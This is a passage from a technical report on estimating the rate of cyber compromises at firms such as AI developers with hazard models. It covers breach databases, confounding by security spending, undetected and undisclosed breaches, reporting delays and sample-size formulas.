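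Duplicate reports are another source of error. Karimi (2024) notes in *From Shares to Shields* that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database often lists the same breach more than once, because companies report to several authorities and release details in stages. A company with customers in many states probably has more duplicates, which would exaggerate the effect of size in a count of incidents. Karimi used a language model to compare the descriptions and identify distinct breaches. A study of first known compromises largely avoids the problem because it needs only each firm's earliest breach.

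### Sector

A sector's share of attacks is a poor guide to its attack rate. Kamiya and colleagues found that service companies had 30 percent of the attacks, finance 27 percent, manufacturing 18 percent, and wholesale and retail 15 percent. After they controlled for company characteristics, the chance of attack was higher in services, wholesale and retail, transportation and communications, and agriculture, forestry and fisheries. It was not higher in finance, perhaps because many financial companies are large and visible, and the regression already controlled for those traits. The result for agriculture is surprising and may depend on very few attacks, since the study had only 153 attacked company-years across nine sectors.

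Leaving sector out can also distort the estimated effects of other characteristics. In the regression, companies with a risk committee on the board had a lower chance of attack. In a simple comparison, such committees could look useless or harmful, because attacked companies were more likely than others to have one. That difference came mainly from financial companies and was not significant without them.

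The standard US industry codes would put most AI developers in business services, alongside advertising agencies and equipment rental firms. A narrower category, such as software developers, would contain more similar firms but fewer events. One way to balance these problems is to treat the sector effects as varying around a common average. The model then pulls a sector's estimate strongly toward the average when the sector has few events, and only slightly when it has many.

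### Strategic value

No accounting figure measures strategic value, but there are three plausible proxies.

| Proxy | Advantage | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets mentioned in annual reports | Public and dated, with a new value every year | Covers customer lists as well as technology, and leaves out most private companies |
| Research spending | Can rank firms by amount | Measures what the technology cost the firm, not what an attacker would gain |
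| Defense or export-controlled work | Closest to what a state would want | May bring stricter security and reporting rules, which also affect the number of known compromises |

Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked companies spent less on research and development than others, which makes research spending look like a poor predictor of attack. But they left out attacks in which no personal information was lost, because companies had no legal duty to disclose them. If a state had stolen designs but no customer records from a company with a large research budget, the sample would have excluded the attack. An AI developer can therefore learn very little from this finding about the risk to its model weights. Research spending may be a better proxy for the value of weights than for that of most technology, since a thief avoids much of the cost of training the model.

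The same study is hard to use for intangible assets, another possible proxy, because its summary links attacks to more intangible assets, while its discussion of the main regression links them to higher asset tangibility. One of these statements is probably a mistake.

Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, tested more directly whether companies with trade secrets are breached more often. They searched annual reports for the terms "trade secret" and "trade secrecy", then looked for breaches in the following year. According to the American Accounting Association's *Firms that refer in annual reports to their trade secrets* (2018), the study covered 39,992 reports from about 7,500 companies. Of those reports, 12,542 mentioned trade secrets, and there were 591 breaches in all. Companies that mentioned trade secrets were about 30 percent more likely to have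 a breach. If the companies were otherwise alike, this would mean about 1.4 breaches per 100 company-years without a mention and 1.8 with one.

The underlying effect of strategic value could be much larger than the 30 percent difference between firms that mention trade secrets and those that don't. Suppose that firms with real strategic value have three times the hazard of firms without it. If they make up 20 percent of the firms that mention trade secrets and 5 percent of those that don't, the two groups will have average hazards of 1.4 and 1.1 times that of firms without strategic value, a ratio of only 1.27. The measure also mixes different kinds of value, because some of the secrets in the study were customer information, such as the data stolen from the retailer Target in 2013.

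The result also depends on adjusting well for sector. Finance, insurance and real estate companies had about a third of the breaches, while manufacturers and service companies together filed more than 80 percent of the reports that mentioned trade secrets. A simple comparison of companies with and without a mention would therefore mix differences related to trade secrets with differences between industries.

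Ettredge and colleagues argued that mentioning trade secrets may itself attract attackers. Their result held when they matched similar companies and when they used firm fixed effects, which compare a company with itself in other years. These checks make it less likely that a lasting difference between companies explains the link, but they can't rule out that a company began to mention trade secrets when it developed something worth stealing. The mention is useful for forecasting either way, but if the secrets themselves attract attackers, deleting the mention may not reduce a company's risk.

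According to the study's abstract, the link between trade secrets and breaches is stronger among younger firms and those with fewer employees. News coverage of the study could easily mislead an AI developer, because Diepenbrock (2018), in *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, reports instead that these firms are more vulnerable to breaches. A small firm could have a lower hazard than a large one and still see a bigger proportional increase from having trade secrets.

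This proxy would hardly vary among frontier AI developers, since all of them have trade secrets. An analyst who wants to distinguish them from other technology companies, or from each other, needs a more detailed scale. It could add points for defense contracts, export-controlled products and models trained above a stated amount of computing power. Someone who has not seen the compromise records should assign the scores, so that known attacks don't influence them.

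### Exchanges as a test of value

An attacker's potential gain is easier to estimate for cryptocurrency exchanges. Many hold their customers' coins, transfers are irreversible, and trading volumes are public. Moore and Christin, in *Beware the Middleman*, studied 40 Bitcoin exchanges up to January 2013. Moore, Christin and Szurdi (2016), in *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, covered 80 exchanges up to March 2015, and Mukherjee and Moore, in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, covered 822 up to 2022.

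Nearly all the models in these studies estimate the chance that an exchange closes and use a breach only as one predictor, though the studies are easy to misread as survival analyses of breaches.

| Study | Exchanges | With a known breach | Models of closure | Models of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Christin | 40 | 9 | Cox | Logistic |
| Moore and colleagues | 80 | 25 or 26 (the paper gives both) | Logistic, by quarter | None |
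| Mukherjee and Moore | 822 | 32 | Logistic and Cox | None |

In the only model of breaches, each doubling of an exchange's daily trading volume multiplied the odds of a breach by 1.67, with a 95 percent interval of 1.18 to 2.85. At that rate, a tenfold increase in volume multiplies the odds by 5.5. Nine breaches are very few for a regression, but the table of exchanges that Moore and Christin published also shows higher volume at breached exchanges, with a median of 816 bitcoins a day against 77 for the rest. But each doubling of volume was associated with a 16 percent lower hazard of closing.

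The breach model has a weakness that a hazard model would avoid. It predicts whether an exchange ever had a breach, with months in operation as a covariate. More months should mean more opportunities for a breach, but the estimated effect was negative, though not significant. Five of the nine breached exchanges later closed, so a breach may well have shortened the time in operation used to predict it.

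The dates in the two earlier studies are good enough to estimate a rough rate. The 40 exchanges operated for a combined 39 years or so, and nine were breached, which gives a hazard of at least 0.23 a year. Moore and colleagues recorded a breach in 27 of 547 exchange-quarters, or about 0.20 a year. Both figures are more than 60 times the annual rate that Kamiya and colleagues found for listed companies, which were typically far larger. What a firm holds can evidently matter more than its size, although many exchanges were also new and poorly run.

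The comparison is loose because the events differ. Moore and colleagues counted any loss of customers' funds through the exchange's negligence or misconduct, including theft by its operators. One exchange, Bitomat, reportedly lost about 17,000 bitcoins when someone restarted a server improperly, which would not count as a compromise under a rule that requires unauthorized access. The revised definition and later news also changed the breach status of three of the original 40 exchanges. One of them, Bitcoin-24.com, had a breach in October 2012 that became public only in March 2013. The gap remains after these changes, with median volumes of about 790 and 100 bitcoins a day.

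Quarterly data give less support to the link with volume. Moore and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of 0.06 between an exchange's volume in a quarter and a breach in that quarter. Because breaches occurred in only 5 percent of quarters, even a real effect would produce a small correlation, so this does not overturn the earlier result.

Four percent of the 822 exchanges had a known breach, compared with 23 percent of the original 40. The difference doesn't show that exchanges became safer, because the larger study included many more obscure exchanges and neither percentage accounts for how long each exchange was at risk.

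The closure models bear on whether censoring is non-informative. Moore and colleagues found that an exchange's odds of closing were 13 times higher in a quarter when it had a breach, so an analyst should not treat an exchange that suddenly disappears as an ordinary censored firm.

### Why heavy spenders can look less safe

Firms that expect attacks have good reason to spend more on security, which can make spending look harmful even when it works. Suppose attackers target 100 of 200 firms, and heavy spending halves a firm's annual risk of compromise, from 10 to 5 percent if it is targeted and from 2 to 1 percent if it is not. If 80 of the targeted firms and 20 of the untargeted firms spend heavily, the heavy spenders have an average annual risk of 4.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the other firms.

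| | Compromises among heavy spenders | Compromises among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted firms | 80 × 5% = 4.0 | 20 × 10% = 2.0 |
| Untargeted firms | 20 × 1% = 0.2 | 80 × 2% = 1.6 |
| All firms | 4.2 per 100 firms | 3.6 per 100 firms |

Firms that spend heavily on security have a compromise rate of 4.2 percent a year, and other firms have a rate of 3.6 percent. A model with spending as its only covariate would give a hazard ratio of about 1.17, although the true hazard ratio is 0.5.

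If the analyst knew which firms were targets, adding that covariate would solve the problem. A rough proxy helps much less. Suppose a measure of strategic value classifies 80 percent of each kind of firm correctly, regardless of spending. Comparing heavy spenders with the rest within each category and combining the results in the standard way gives a ratio of about 0.92, so spending now looks slightly helpful, but most of its benefit is still hidden. A 30 percent difference between firms that mention trade secrets and firms that don't suggests that real proxies may be weaker than this one.

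### Two hospital studies that disagree

Few firms publish their security budgets, so researchers have mostly counted the security tools a firm uses. They often study US hospitals because a commercial database records which tools each hospital has.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), the hospital study mentioned earlier, fitted a Cox model to 2,386 US healthcare organizations. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the study used data from 2005 to 2009 and called an investment proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came after one. It linked proactive investment to fewer failures, and investment had a stronger link with external failures than with internal ones. In a version of the model that expressed investment in money, each additional unit of proactive investment had a hazard ratio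 of 0.960. The ratio for reactive investment was 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

This comparison is hard to interpret because, by definition, only an organization that has already had a breach can make a reactive investment. The study therefore partly compares organizations with a clean record to others that have already proved vulnerable. This may also explain why Kwon and Johnson found a hazard ratio of 0.056 in the absence of legal pressure when they classified organizations only as proactive or not. It is hard to believe that buying the same tools earlier reduces the hazard eighteenfold. Their model includes a correction for organizations choosing their own strategy, but such corrections depend on assumptions about how they chose.

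The spending figures add less information than they seem to, because Kwon and Johnson had no actual budgets. They multiplied each tool's average price by the size of the organization. They priced intrusion detection at $354.50 per user over three years, for example, and antivirus software at $90. Two hospitals with the same tools therefore differ in estimated spending only if they differ in size. Size had one of the strongest effects in the model, with a hazard ratio of about 5 for each unit of the bed-size measure. An analyst with real budgets should divide them by revenue or headcount, so that spending does not become a second measure of size.

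*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite overall relationship. The study followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with 938 breaches, and counted how many of about ten security tools each hospital had. At the start of the period, each extra tool was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of a breach. The model used each hospital's average number of tools over all nine years, so its predictor for a breach included tools the hospital bought afterward. Angst and colleagues checked for this by relating tools in one year to breaches in later years, and the reverse, and the results barely changed.

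Angst and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing hospitals into substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, and symbolic adopters, which install tools largely for appearances. The link between tools and breaches worsened over time among symbolic adopters but did not change significantly among substantive adopters. This explanation is plausible, but nobody observed how the hospitals used their tools. The statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breaches developed over time, and the researchers then interpreted the groups using characteristics such as age and ownership. One group's worse breach record is therefore partly a result of the sorting.

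The studies also counted breaches differently. When a health system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it for every hospital in the system, while Kwon and Johnson apparently did not. As a result, Angst and colleagues had 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, and Kwon and Johnson had 234. Counting by hospital probably also explains why Angst and colleagues' yearly count jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell back to 37 in 2007. If large systems buy more tools, counting their breaches once per hospital would make tools look harmful. The 938 breaches also contain much less independent information than 938 separate intrusions would.

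### Lags, instruments and outside measurements

Lagging the spending measure helps account for firms that spend more after a breach, but not for firms that spend more because they expect attacks. In the invented example, all the spending comes before any compromise, so a one-year lag would still give 4.2 and 3.6 percent. This may be why Angst and colleagues found that lags made so little difference.

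Knowing when a firm adopted a security measure can at least show whether the measure or the breach came first. Among 20 exchanges that had a breach and offered two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, Moore and colleagues could confirm that 15 had adopted it before the breach. Most of these exchanges therefore did not adopt it in response to the breach. But two-factor authentication is a poor test of whether defenses prevent breaches, because it mainly protects customers' accounts, and the study did not count attacks on individual customers as breaches.

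Firm fixed effects can remove lasting differences in how attractive firms are to attackers, but they work poorly with first events because a firm's first known compromise always falls in its last year at risk. Anything that tends to grow over time, such as a security budget, will therefore be highest in that year and look like a cause of the compromise.

An instrument is a variable that changes how much security a firm has but has no other connection to its chance of a compromise. For their instrument, Gandal and colleagues used a security directive that the Israeli government issued in June 2017. All 993 firms in their analysis knew about the directive, and 384 said they had fully implemented it. After allowing for other characteristics, full implementation raised the chance of having all six basic controls, such as encryption and up-to-date software, by 15.4 percentage points. Firms that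 fully implemented the directive were also about 5.8 points less likely to have an incident. If the directive reduced incidents only through these controls, having all six lowered the chance of an incident by about 38 percentage points (5.8 divided by 15.4).

Firms with all six controls were almost 10 percentage points more likely to report an incident when the analysis did not use the instrument. Having all six controls reduced the predicted chance for the riskiest firms from 80 to 42 percent once the instrument was included. This is the most direct evidence that the positive link between controls and incidents in ordinary data is misleading, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The estimate has a p-value of 0.09 and a 95 percent interval from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase.

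The main objection is that the calculation probably makes the six controls look too effective. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant. A vigilant firm probably also trains its staff better and configures its systems more carefully. The six yes-or-no questions would not measure these precautions, so the calculation counts their benefits as effects of the six controls. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge a different flaw, that some firms may have implemented the directive because of an incident, and argue that this makes their estimate too small. It is hard to tell which error is larger. The broad definition of an incident is another reason not to apply the 38-point figure to a study of intrusions.

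Security measurements taken from outside a firm don't rely on what the firm reports. Gandal and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Liu and others used misconfigured networks and malicious traffic from them to predict which organizations would later report a breach. In 2017, Nagle and others linked the number of open ports on a network, which are points where it accepts connections, to signs of hijacked computers on it. An analyst can collect such data on the same date for every firm, including private AI developers. The data reflect how well a firm maintains its systems rather than how much it spends.

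Such scans have three limitations in a hazard model. Malicious traffic from a firm's network may mean that an intruder is already inside, in which case the covariate is an early sign of the event, not a cause of it. The scans also cover only what is visible from the internet, so they could not show whether an AI developer restricts which employees can copy its model weights. Like lagged spending, they also don't reveal which firms attackers want to target, so the model still needs a measure of strategic value.

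### Forecasting a rate and choosing a budget

A covariate can improve a forecast even if it has no causal effect. In the invented example, an insurer who knows only that a firm spends heavily should predict 4.2 percent. A heavy spender considering a budget cut needs the causal ratio of 0.5. If it used the insurer's model, it would expect the cut to reduce its risk by about 14 percent, but the cut would double it.

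The Israeli survey shows how the two kinds of estimate can be consistent. High-tech firms were about 21 points more likely than similar firms to have all six basic controls. Using the instrument, Gandal and colleagues estimated that being a high-tech firm raised the chance of an incident by 14 points at a given level of security. If the full set of controls lowers that chance by 38 points, high-tech firms' better security would offset about 8 of the 14 points, leaving them roughly 6 points above similar firms. A forecaster needs the 6-point figure when a firm's controls are unknown, but the full 14 points apply to a high-tech firm known to lack them.

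An AI developer using a model of other firms is in a similar position, because it already knows it is an attractive target. In the invented example, the model based on spending alone would predict a 3.6 percent annual risk for a targeted firm with a small security budget, whose real risk is 10 percent. Unless the analyst has a good measure of strategic value, it is probably better to leave spending out of the fitted model and calculate the forecast under several assumed effects of spending, such as hazard ratios of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for a well-defended firm.

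## When compromises go undetected or undisclosed

The models so far estimate how often firms have a compromise that becomes known. An AI developer planning its defenses needs the rate of all compromises, including those that nobody discovers or that the victim keeps quiet. The difference depends on the detection probability, d, the chance that someone discovers a compromise and the analyst learns of it.

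If compromises arrive at a firm at a constant rate r, and each becomes known independently with probability d, then

known hazard = r × d.

The chance of no known compromise by time t is therefore exp(−rdt). If r is 10 percent a year and d is 0.3, the hazard of a known compromise is 3 percent a year, and 74 percent of firms have no known compromise after ten years. But only 37 percent of firms, exp(−1), have had no compromise at all, so about half of the firms with no known compromise have had at least one that was undetected or undisclosed.

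The data alone cannot separate the rate of compromise, r, from the share of compromises that become known, d, because the likelihood contains only their product. A rate of 3 percent with every compromise known fits any set of records exactly as well as a rate of 30 percent with one in ten known. Adding more firms would make the estimate of the product more precise, but it would not show which combination is right.

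The formula also assumes that a firm with a secret compromise can have another. If the first intruder stayed permanently and no second compromise could follow, 81 percent of firms would have no known compromise after ten years. Over those years, the known hazard would fall from 3 percent a year to 1.4 percent, even though r stayed constant.

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) follows earlier work by Romanosky in dividing the process by which a compromise enters the data into detection, reporting and recording. If the firm detects 70 percent of compromises and reports 60 percent of those, and a database records 70 percent of the reports, d is about 0.3.

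### Covariates that act through detection

If the detection probability d is the same for every firm, hazard ratios are still correct and only the baseline hazard is too low. If d varies between firms, the hazard ratio for known compromises is the ratio of the compromise rates multiplied by the ratio of the detection probabilities.

Suppose heavy security spending halves a firm's compromise rate from 10 to 5 percent a year and doubles d, the share of compromises that become known, from 0.3 to 0.6. The known hazard is 3 percent either way, so the hazard ratio is 1 and the spending looks useless. If the spending only improved detection, the ratio would be 2 and the spending would look harmful.

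This problem is separate from the tendency of threatened firms to spend more, and an instrumental variable does not solve it. Even if a government directive raised security spending at random, the extra spending would still uncover more compromises. Gandal and colleagues' data cover only incidents that firms knew about, so the benefit they estimated from Israel's directive could be too small.

Strategic value can have the opposite problem. If it triples the compromise rate but attracts attackers skilled enough to cut d to a third of its previous value, the hazard ratio is again 1.

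### Repeat breaches and notification laws

*Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2018) reports a hazard ratio that could easily be a detection effect. It uses Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data on 2,488 breaches at 2,221 organizations between 2010 and 2016. For each breach, it measures the time from publication to the publication of the organization's next breach, and treats that time as right-censored if there was no next breach. There were 267 repeat breaches, at 172 organizations.

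The hazard of another breach was 1.48 times as high where state law required organizations to notify the attorney general. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about 1.1 to 2.0. This estimate assumes a constant baseline hazard, but Weibull and Gompertz models give similar ratios of 1.43 and 1.48.

Taken literally, the ratio means that organizations in these states were breached again sooner. Those organizations might be more attractive targets, or publicity about one breach might draw other attackers. Alternatively, breaches may have been equally common everywhere, and the law made more of them public. Raising d from 0.40 to 0.59 would produce the whole effect.

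Buckman and colleagues favor the reporting explanation, which is more plausible because a duty to notify an official directly affects reporting and has no obvious way of causing breaches. But it does not fit the hazard ratio of 0.70 where the law required notice to credit reporting agencies, which should also bring breaches to light. Buckman and colleagues suggest that this kind of notice may hurt organizations more, which could give them a stronger reason to prevent another breach. The result is also less stable, with hazard ratios of 0.77 in the Weibull model and 0.89 in the Gompertz model, neither statistically significant.

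The sample contains only organizations with a known breach, so it cannot show how long firms go before their first. Notification laws also affect which organizations enter such a sample. Many of the breaches were not intrusions. Only 37 percent involved hacking, and others involved lost laptops or paper records.

Some percentages in the paper's text do not match its table of hazard ratios:

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio in the table | Increase it implies | Increase given in the text |
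|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to attorney general | 1.478 | 48% | 137% |
| State has a notification law | 4.952 | 395% | 492% |
| Records compromised (per log unit) | 1.086 | 9% | 108% |

The text overstates the attorney-general effect almost threefold. Even the table's ratio for having any notification law is unreliable, because only about two of the repeat breaches were in states without such a law.

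### How many breaches stay hidden

Differences between state laws give a rough idea of how many breaches stay out of public view. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) modeled the number of publicly reported breaches by state and sector in 2014 and 2015, adjusting for the number of firms. States whose attorney general published notification letters had 43 percent more reported breaches. Where the attorney general received the letters but did not publish them, the difference was 5 percent and not statistically significant. Requiring firms to notify credit agencies was linked to 34 percent more reported breaches, the opposite direction from Buckman and colleagues' result. Letting firms stay silent if they judged harm to customers unlikely was linked to 21 percent fewer.

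Bisogni and colleagues then estimated that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 if every state had published the letters, required notice to credit agencies and removed the harm exemption. The number reported was 781, about 62 percent of that estimate. This calculation assumes that firms in the same sector are equally likely to be breached in every state. If they are not, the model counts some differences in r as differences in d.

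Even if the assumption holds, 62 percent is probably too high an estimate of d, because the figure of 1,264 leaves out breaches that firms never detected or would have hidden despite stricter laws. Bisogni and colleagues note that Dutch authorities received 2,300 notifications in the first quarter of 2017 alone, although firms may over-report when the authority keeps notifications private.

The FBI obtained a more direct measurement when it spent seven months inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see the victims whether or not they came forward. Its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20 percent of them had reported potential problems to law enforcement, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023). Ransomware victims learn of the attack when they receive the ransom demand, so the low figure mostly reflects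 reluctance to report. When an intruder quietly copies files, the victim also has to detect the intrusion, which could make d lower still. However, reporting an attack to the police doesn't necessarily make it public, and some victims who avoid the police may still end up in the news.

*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, citing earlier work suggesting that only about 3 percent of incidents become public. That figure covers incidents in general, so it may be too low for serious intrusions. Ali and Hicks also used freedom of information requests to find 30 cybersecurity incidents reported in 2024 under UK rules for essential services. Over a slightly different 12 months, the National Cyber Security Centre handled 89 incidents that it classed as significant or highly significant.

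The counts of 30 and 89 cover different organizations and events, so dividing one by the other would not give a detection probability. The UK rules apply to incidents that significantly disrupt a service, and all five reportable cyberattacks on healthcare in England were ransomware. A spy who copied data without disrupting a service could fall outside the rules. The theft of model weights could go unreported under a similar rule for the same reason.

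Whether a compromise is disclosed also depends on its severity and on the firm. Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later uncovered, and summarized the research in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 percent in the month after a company promptly disclosed an attack, and by 3.56 percent in the month after outsiders revealed one. They concluded that companies hide their more severe attacks. The larger fall might only reflect investors punishing concealment, but estimates of the damage and an index of severity also supported their conclusion. Companies that disclosed attacks had more analyst coverage and stronger governance, and were more often in high-tech industries. A hazard model could therefore make well-governed companies look less secure than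 they are.

Sector comparisons have the same weakness. Bisogni and colleagues found that the rate of reported breaches was about 9 times as high for medical firms as for retail and other businesses, and about 12 times as high for educational institutions. But hacking made up an unusually large share of the breaches in retail and other businesses, and accidental disclosure made up an unusually small share. Bisogni and colleagues took this as a sign that these businesses miss or do not report many breaches. Estimates based on such data could therefore be too low for an AI developer classed as an ordinary business.

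Public breaches can still be missing from a particular database. For 2014, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330 breaches and the Identity Theft Resource Center, another US nonprofit, listed 783. An analyst using only the first list would have had at most 42 percent of the breaches in the two lists combined.

### Delay and the most recent years

Compromises that will eventually become known are also missing from the data at first. To measure this delay, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, studied notifications to the attorneys general of eight US states. They used only data from after each state made notification mandatory, because a new law can greatly change the number of notifications. In Australia, for example, notifications rose by 712 percent in the first year of mandatory reporting.

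The share of breaches reported in the quarter they occurred fell from more than 30 percent in 2017 to less than 15 percent in 2021. For larger breaches in California, the time it took for 65 percent to be reported rose from two quarters in early 2012 to three in late 2021. Most states do not publish discovery dates, so the study's data cannot show whether firms had become slower to detect breaches or slower to disclose them.

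These delays can reverse a trend in the data. Breaches became less frequent after 2020 in the raw counts, but more frequent once Avanzi and colleagues added an estimate of breaches that had occurred but had not yet been reported.

Databases add a further delay. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) found that in Advisen, a large commercial database, the median time from an event to its first notice was 33 days, while the median time from first notice to entry in the database was 538 days. The second delay was so long partly because Advisen added many older events between 2016 and 2018. When Eling and colleagues reconstructed the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, each version showed incidents declining in its latest years.

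Late reports can have a large effect on a hazard model. Suppose the hazard of a known compromise would be a steady 5 percent a year if all reports were in. When the study closes, half of the reports for the latest year have arrived, along with 85 percent for the year before, 95 percent for the year before that, and all the earlier ones. Over the last three years, the hazard will appear to fall to 4.75, then 4.25, then 2.5 percent, as if security had suddenly improved.

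Delay also makes new entrants look safer than older firms. In this example, firms observed for only the last two years would have an apparent hazard of about 3.4 percent, compared with about 4.7 percent for firms observed for ten years. The hazard ratio would be about 0.73, although the two groups have the same risk. A study with many young AI developers could easily have this problem.

The simplest remedy is to use two closing dates, as in the OpenAI example, which drops the most recent years. Statisticians call this back-censoring. *Estimation for multistate models subject to reporting delays and incomplete event adjudication* (2023) describes it as naive and points to more efficient methods. Back-censoring is especially damaging for AI developers because it discards the years that matter most to them.

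Another option is to weight each firm-year by the share of its reports that should have arrived by now. With 100 firm-years in each of the last three years, the example would have about 11.5 known events. Dividing by 300 firm-years gives 3.8 percent, but dividing by the weighted total of 230 (50 + 85 + 95) gives the correct 5 percent.

The weights are based on past delays, so they will be too high if delays are getting longer. They also miss the slowest reports. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) presents a model that predicts how many recent breaches have yet to be reported. Of 91 breaches that occurred in January 2022 and became public by the end of that year, only 5 were public within the month. But the model excludes any breach that took more than a year to report. Correcting for delay also cannot account for compromises that never become known.

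### Reporting a range instead of one rate

The data cannot determine d, so the analyst should choose a plausible range for it, divide the known hazard by values across that range, and publish all the results. The table below shows these results for the twelve invented firms, whose known hazard was 4.7 percent a year.

| Detection probability | Where the value comes from | All compromises, per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Firms with ten clean years that had a secret compromise |
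|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every compromise becomes known | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0% |
| 0.6 | Estimate from US state laws | 7.8% | 7.5% | 27% |
| 0.2 | Hive victims who reported | 24% | 21% | 85% |
| 0.03 | Estimate cited by Ali and Hicks | 157% | 79% | Nearly 100% |

The analyst should explain why each of these values is plausible for the chosen event rule, since none measures exactly what the study needs. For intrusions into internal systems, 0.2 to 0.6 might be a reasonable starting range, with lower values for skilled attackers. Across that range, the estimated rate varies by a factor of three, before allowing for sampling error. Sampling error matters more than uncertainty about d when there are only four events, but less when there are 30.

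The analyst could instead give d a prior and report a single average. But that average would depend heavily on the prior no matter how many firms the study included, so the analyst should still report the separate results.

A single value of d is also too simple if some attackers hide better than others. With two groups of attackers, the known hazard is the sum of the groups' actual rates, each multiplied by that group's detection probability. Suppose states account for 15 percent of the twelve firms' known hazard, matching their share of external actors in Verizon's data, and that d is 0.1 for state attackers and 0.5 for everyone else. State compromises would then have a known hazard of 0.7 percent a year and an actual rate of 7.1 percent. The total rate of compromise would be 15 percent a year, and states would be responsible for 47 percent of all compromises.

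Hazard ratios need the same adjustment. In the invented data, high-value firms had 3.7 times the known hazard of other firms. If their compromises are half as likely to become known as those of other firms, the true ratio is 7.4. If they are twice as likely, it is 1.85. It also helps to report how large a difference in detection would explain the whole result. For the attorney-general ratio of 1.48, detection would have to be 48 percent more likely where the law required notice, which is easy to believe. A ratio of 10 would be much harder to explain this way.

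Outside data can narrow the range. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) uses survey data to estimate how likely victims are to report a crime, then corrects police records for the missing crimes. A confidential survey of firms could support a similar correction for compromises that firms detect but do not disclose, though not for those they never detect.

Another method, capture-recapture, estimates the total number of breaches from the overlap between two databases. If one list has 300 breaches, another has 400, and 200 appear on both, the second list has captured two-thirds of the first. If it has captured the same share of all breaches, there are 600 in total. The method requires the lists to be independent, but breach databases often share sources. Advisen, for example, uses Privacy Rights Clearinghouse as a source. Shared sources increase the overlap and make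 the estimated total too low. Breaches that never become public will be missing from both lists, so the method is better suited to estimating how many public breaches a database has missed.

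## Testing whether firm characteristics improve on the pooled rate

Adding firm characteristics to a hazard model almost always improves its fit to the firms used to estimate it, even when the characteristics have nothing to do with compromises. The model should therefore be tested on other firms. Whether it predicts better than the pooled rate there depends mostly on the number of events in the data.

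### How many events a study needs

In 1983 the statistician David Schoenfeld published a formula for the number of events needed to detect a given hazard ratio. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives it for two groups of equal size. With d events in total, the estimated log hazard ratio has a variance of about 4/d. For a test at the usual 5 percent significance level to detect a real difference 80 percent of the time, the true log hazard ratio must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero. Solving for d gives

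d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log HR)².

Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 requires about 66 first known compromises. At an average hazard of 5 percent a year, that would take about 1,320 firm-years of observation, or nearly 170 firms, each followed for ten years or until its first known compromise, whichever comes first.

If the groups are unequal, 1/(p(1 − p)) replaces the 4, where p is the share of firms in one group. CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives this version but describes p as the event rate in the population. An analyst who entered an event rate of 5 percent would conclude that a study of two equal groups needs 344 events instead of 66.

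| True hazard ratio | Events needed, equal groups | Events needed, one group with 10% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 457 | 1,267 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 531 |
| 2 | 66 | 182 |
| 3 | 27 | 73 |

These numbers are approximate. According to *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026), the formula assumes that risks are small to moderate and not very different between the groups.

The formula helps explain why some of the studies discussed earlier found clear effects and others did not. Ettredge and colleagues had 591 breaches, and 31 percent of their reports mentioned trade secrets. Detecting a ratio of 1.3 with that split takes about 530 events, so their sample was large enough. Whitman and colleagues had 31 events, enough to reliably detect only ratios of about 2.7 or more between equal groups.

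Statistically significant estimates from small studies also tend to be too large. With 31 events and equal groups, an estimated ratio has to be at least 2.0 to be significant. If the true ratio is 1.5, any significant result in the right direction from a study of that size will be an overestimate.

As with the pooled rate, adding firms with no known compromise hardly helps. Hsieh and Lavori (2000), in *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates*, used simulations to show that these censored observations add no power to the test, so more firms help only because some of them will have a compromise. For models with several covariates, Hsieh and Lavori divide the required number of events by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in the tested covariate that the others explain. If size and sector explain half the variation in strategic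 value, detecting a ratio of 2 for strategic value takes about 131 events.

### Too many characteristics, too few compromises

A common rule of thumb allows one covariate for every ten events. It comes from simulations by Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues in the mid-1990s, in which having fewer events per covariate led to biased estimates and unreliable confidence intervals. In 2007, Vittinghoff and McCulloch simulated a wider range of cases and found that serious problems were fairly uncommon with five to nine events per covariate. In 2016, van Smeden and colleagues argued that the number ten had no good justification, at least for logistic regression, and that simulations had disagreed partly because they handled the most extreme data sets differently.

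The rule is still a useful warning. With 31 events, it would allow three covariates, and a sector variable with ten categories would count as nine. But meeting it does not guarantee accurate forecasts, because the simulations mainly tested whether the coefficients and their confidence intervals were reliable.

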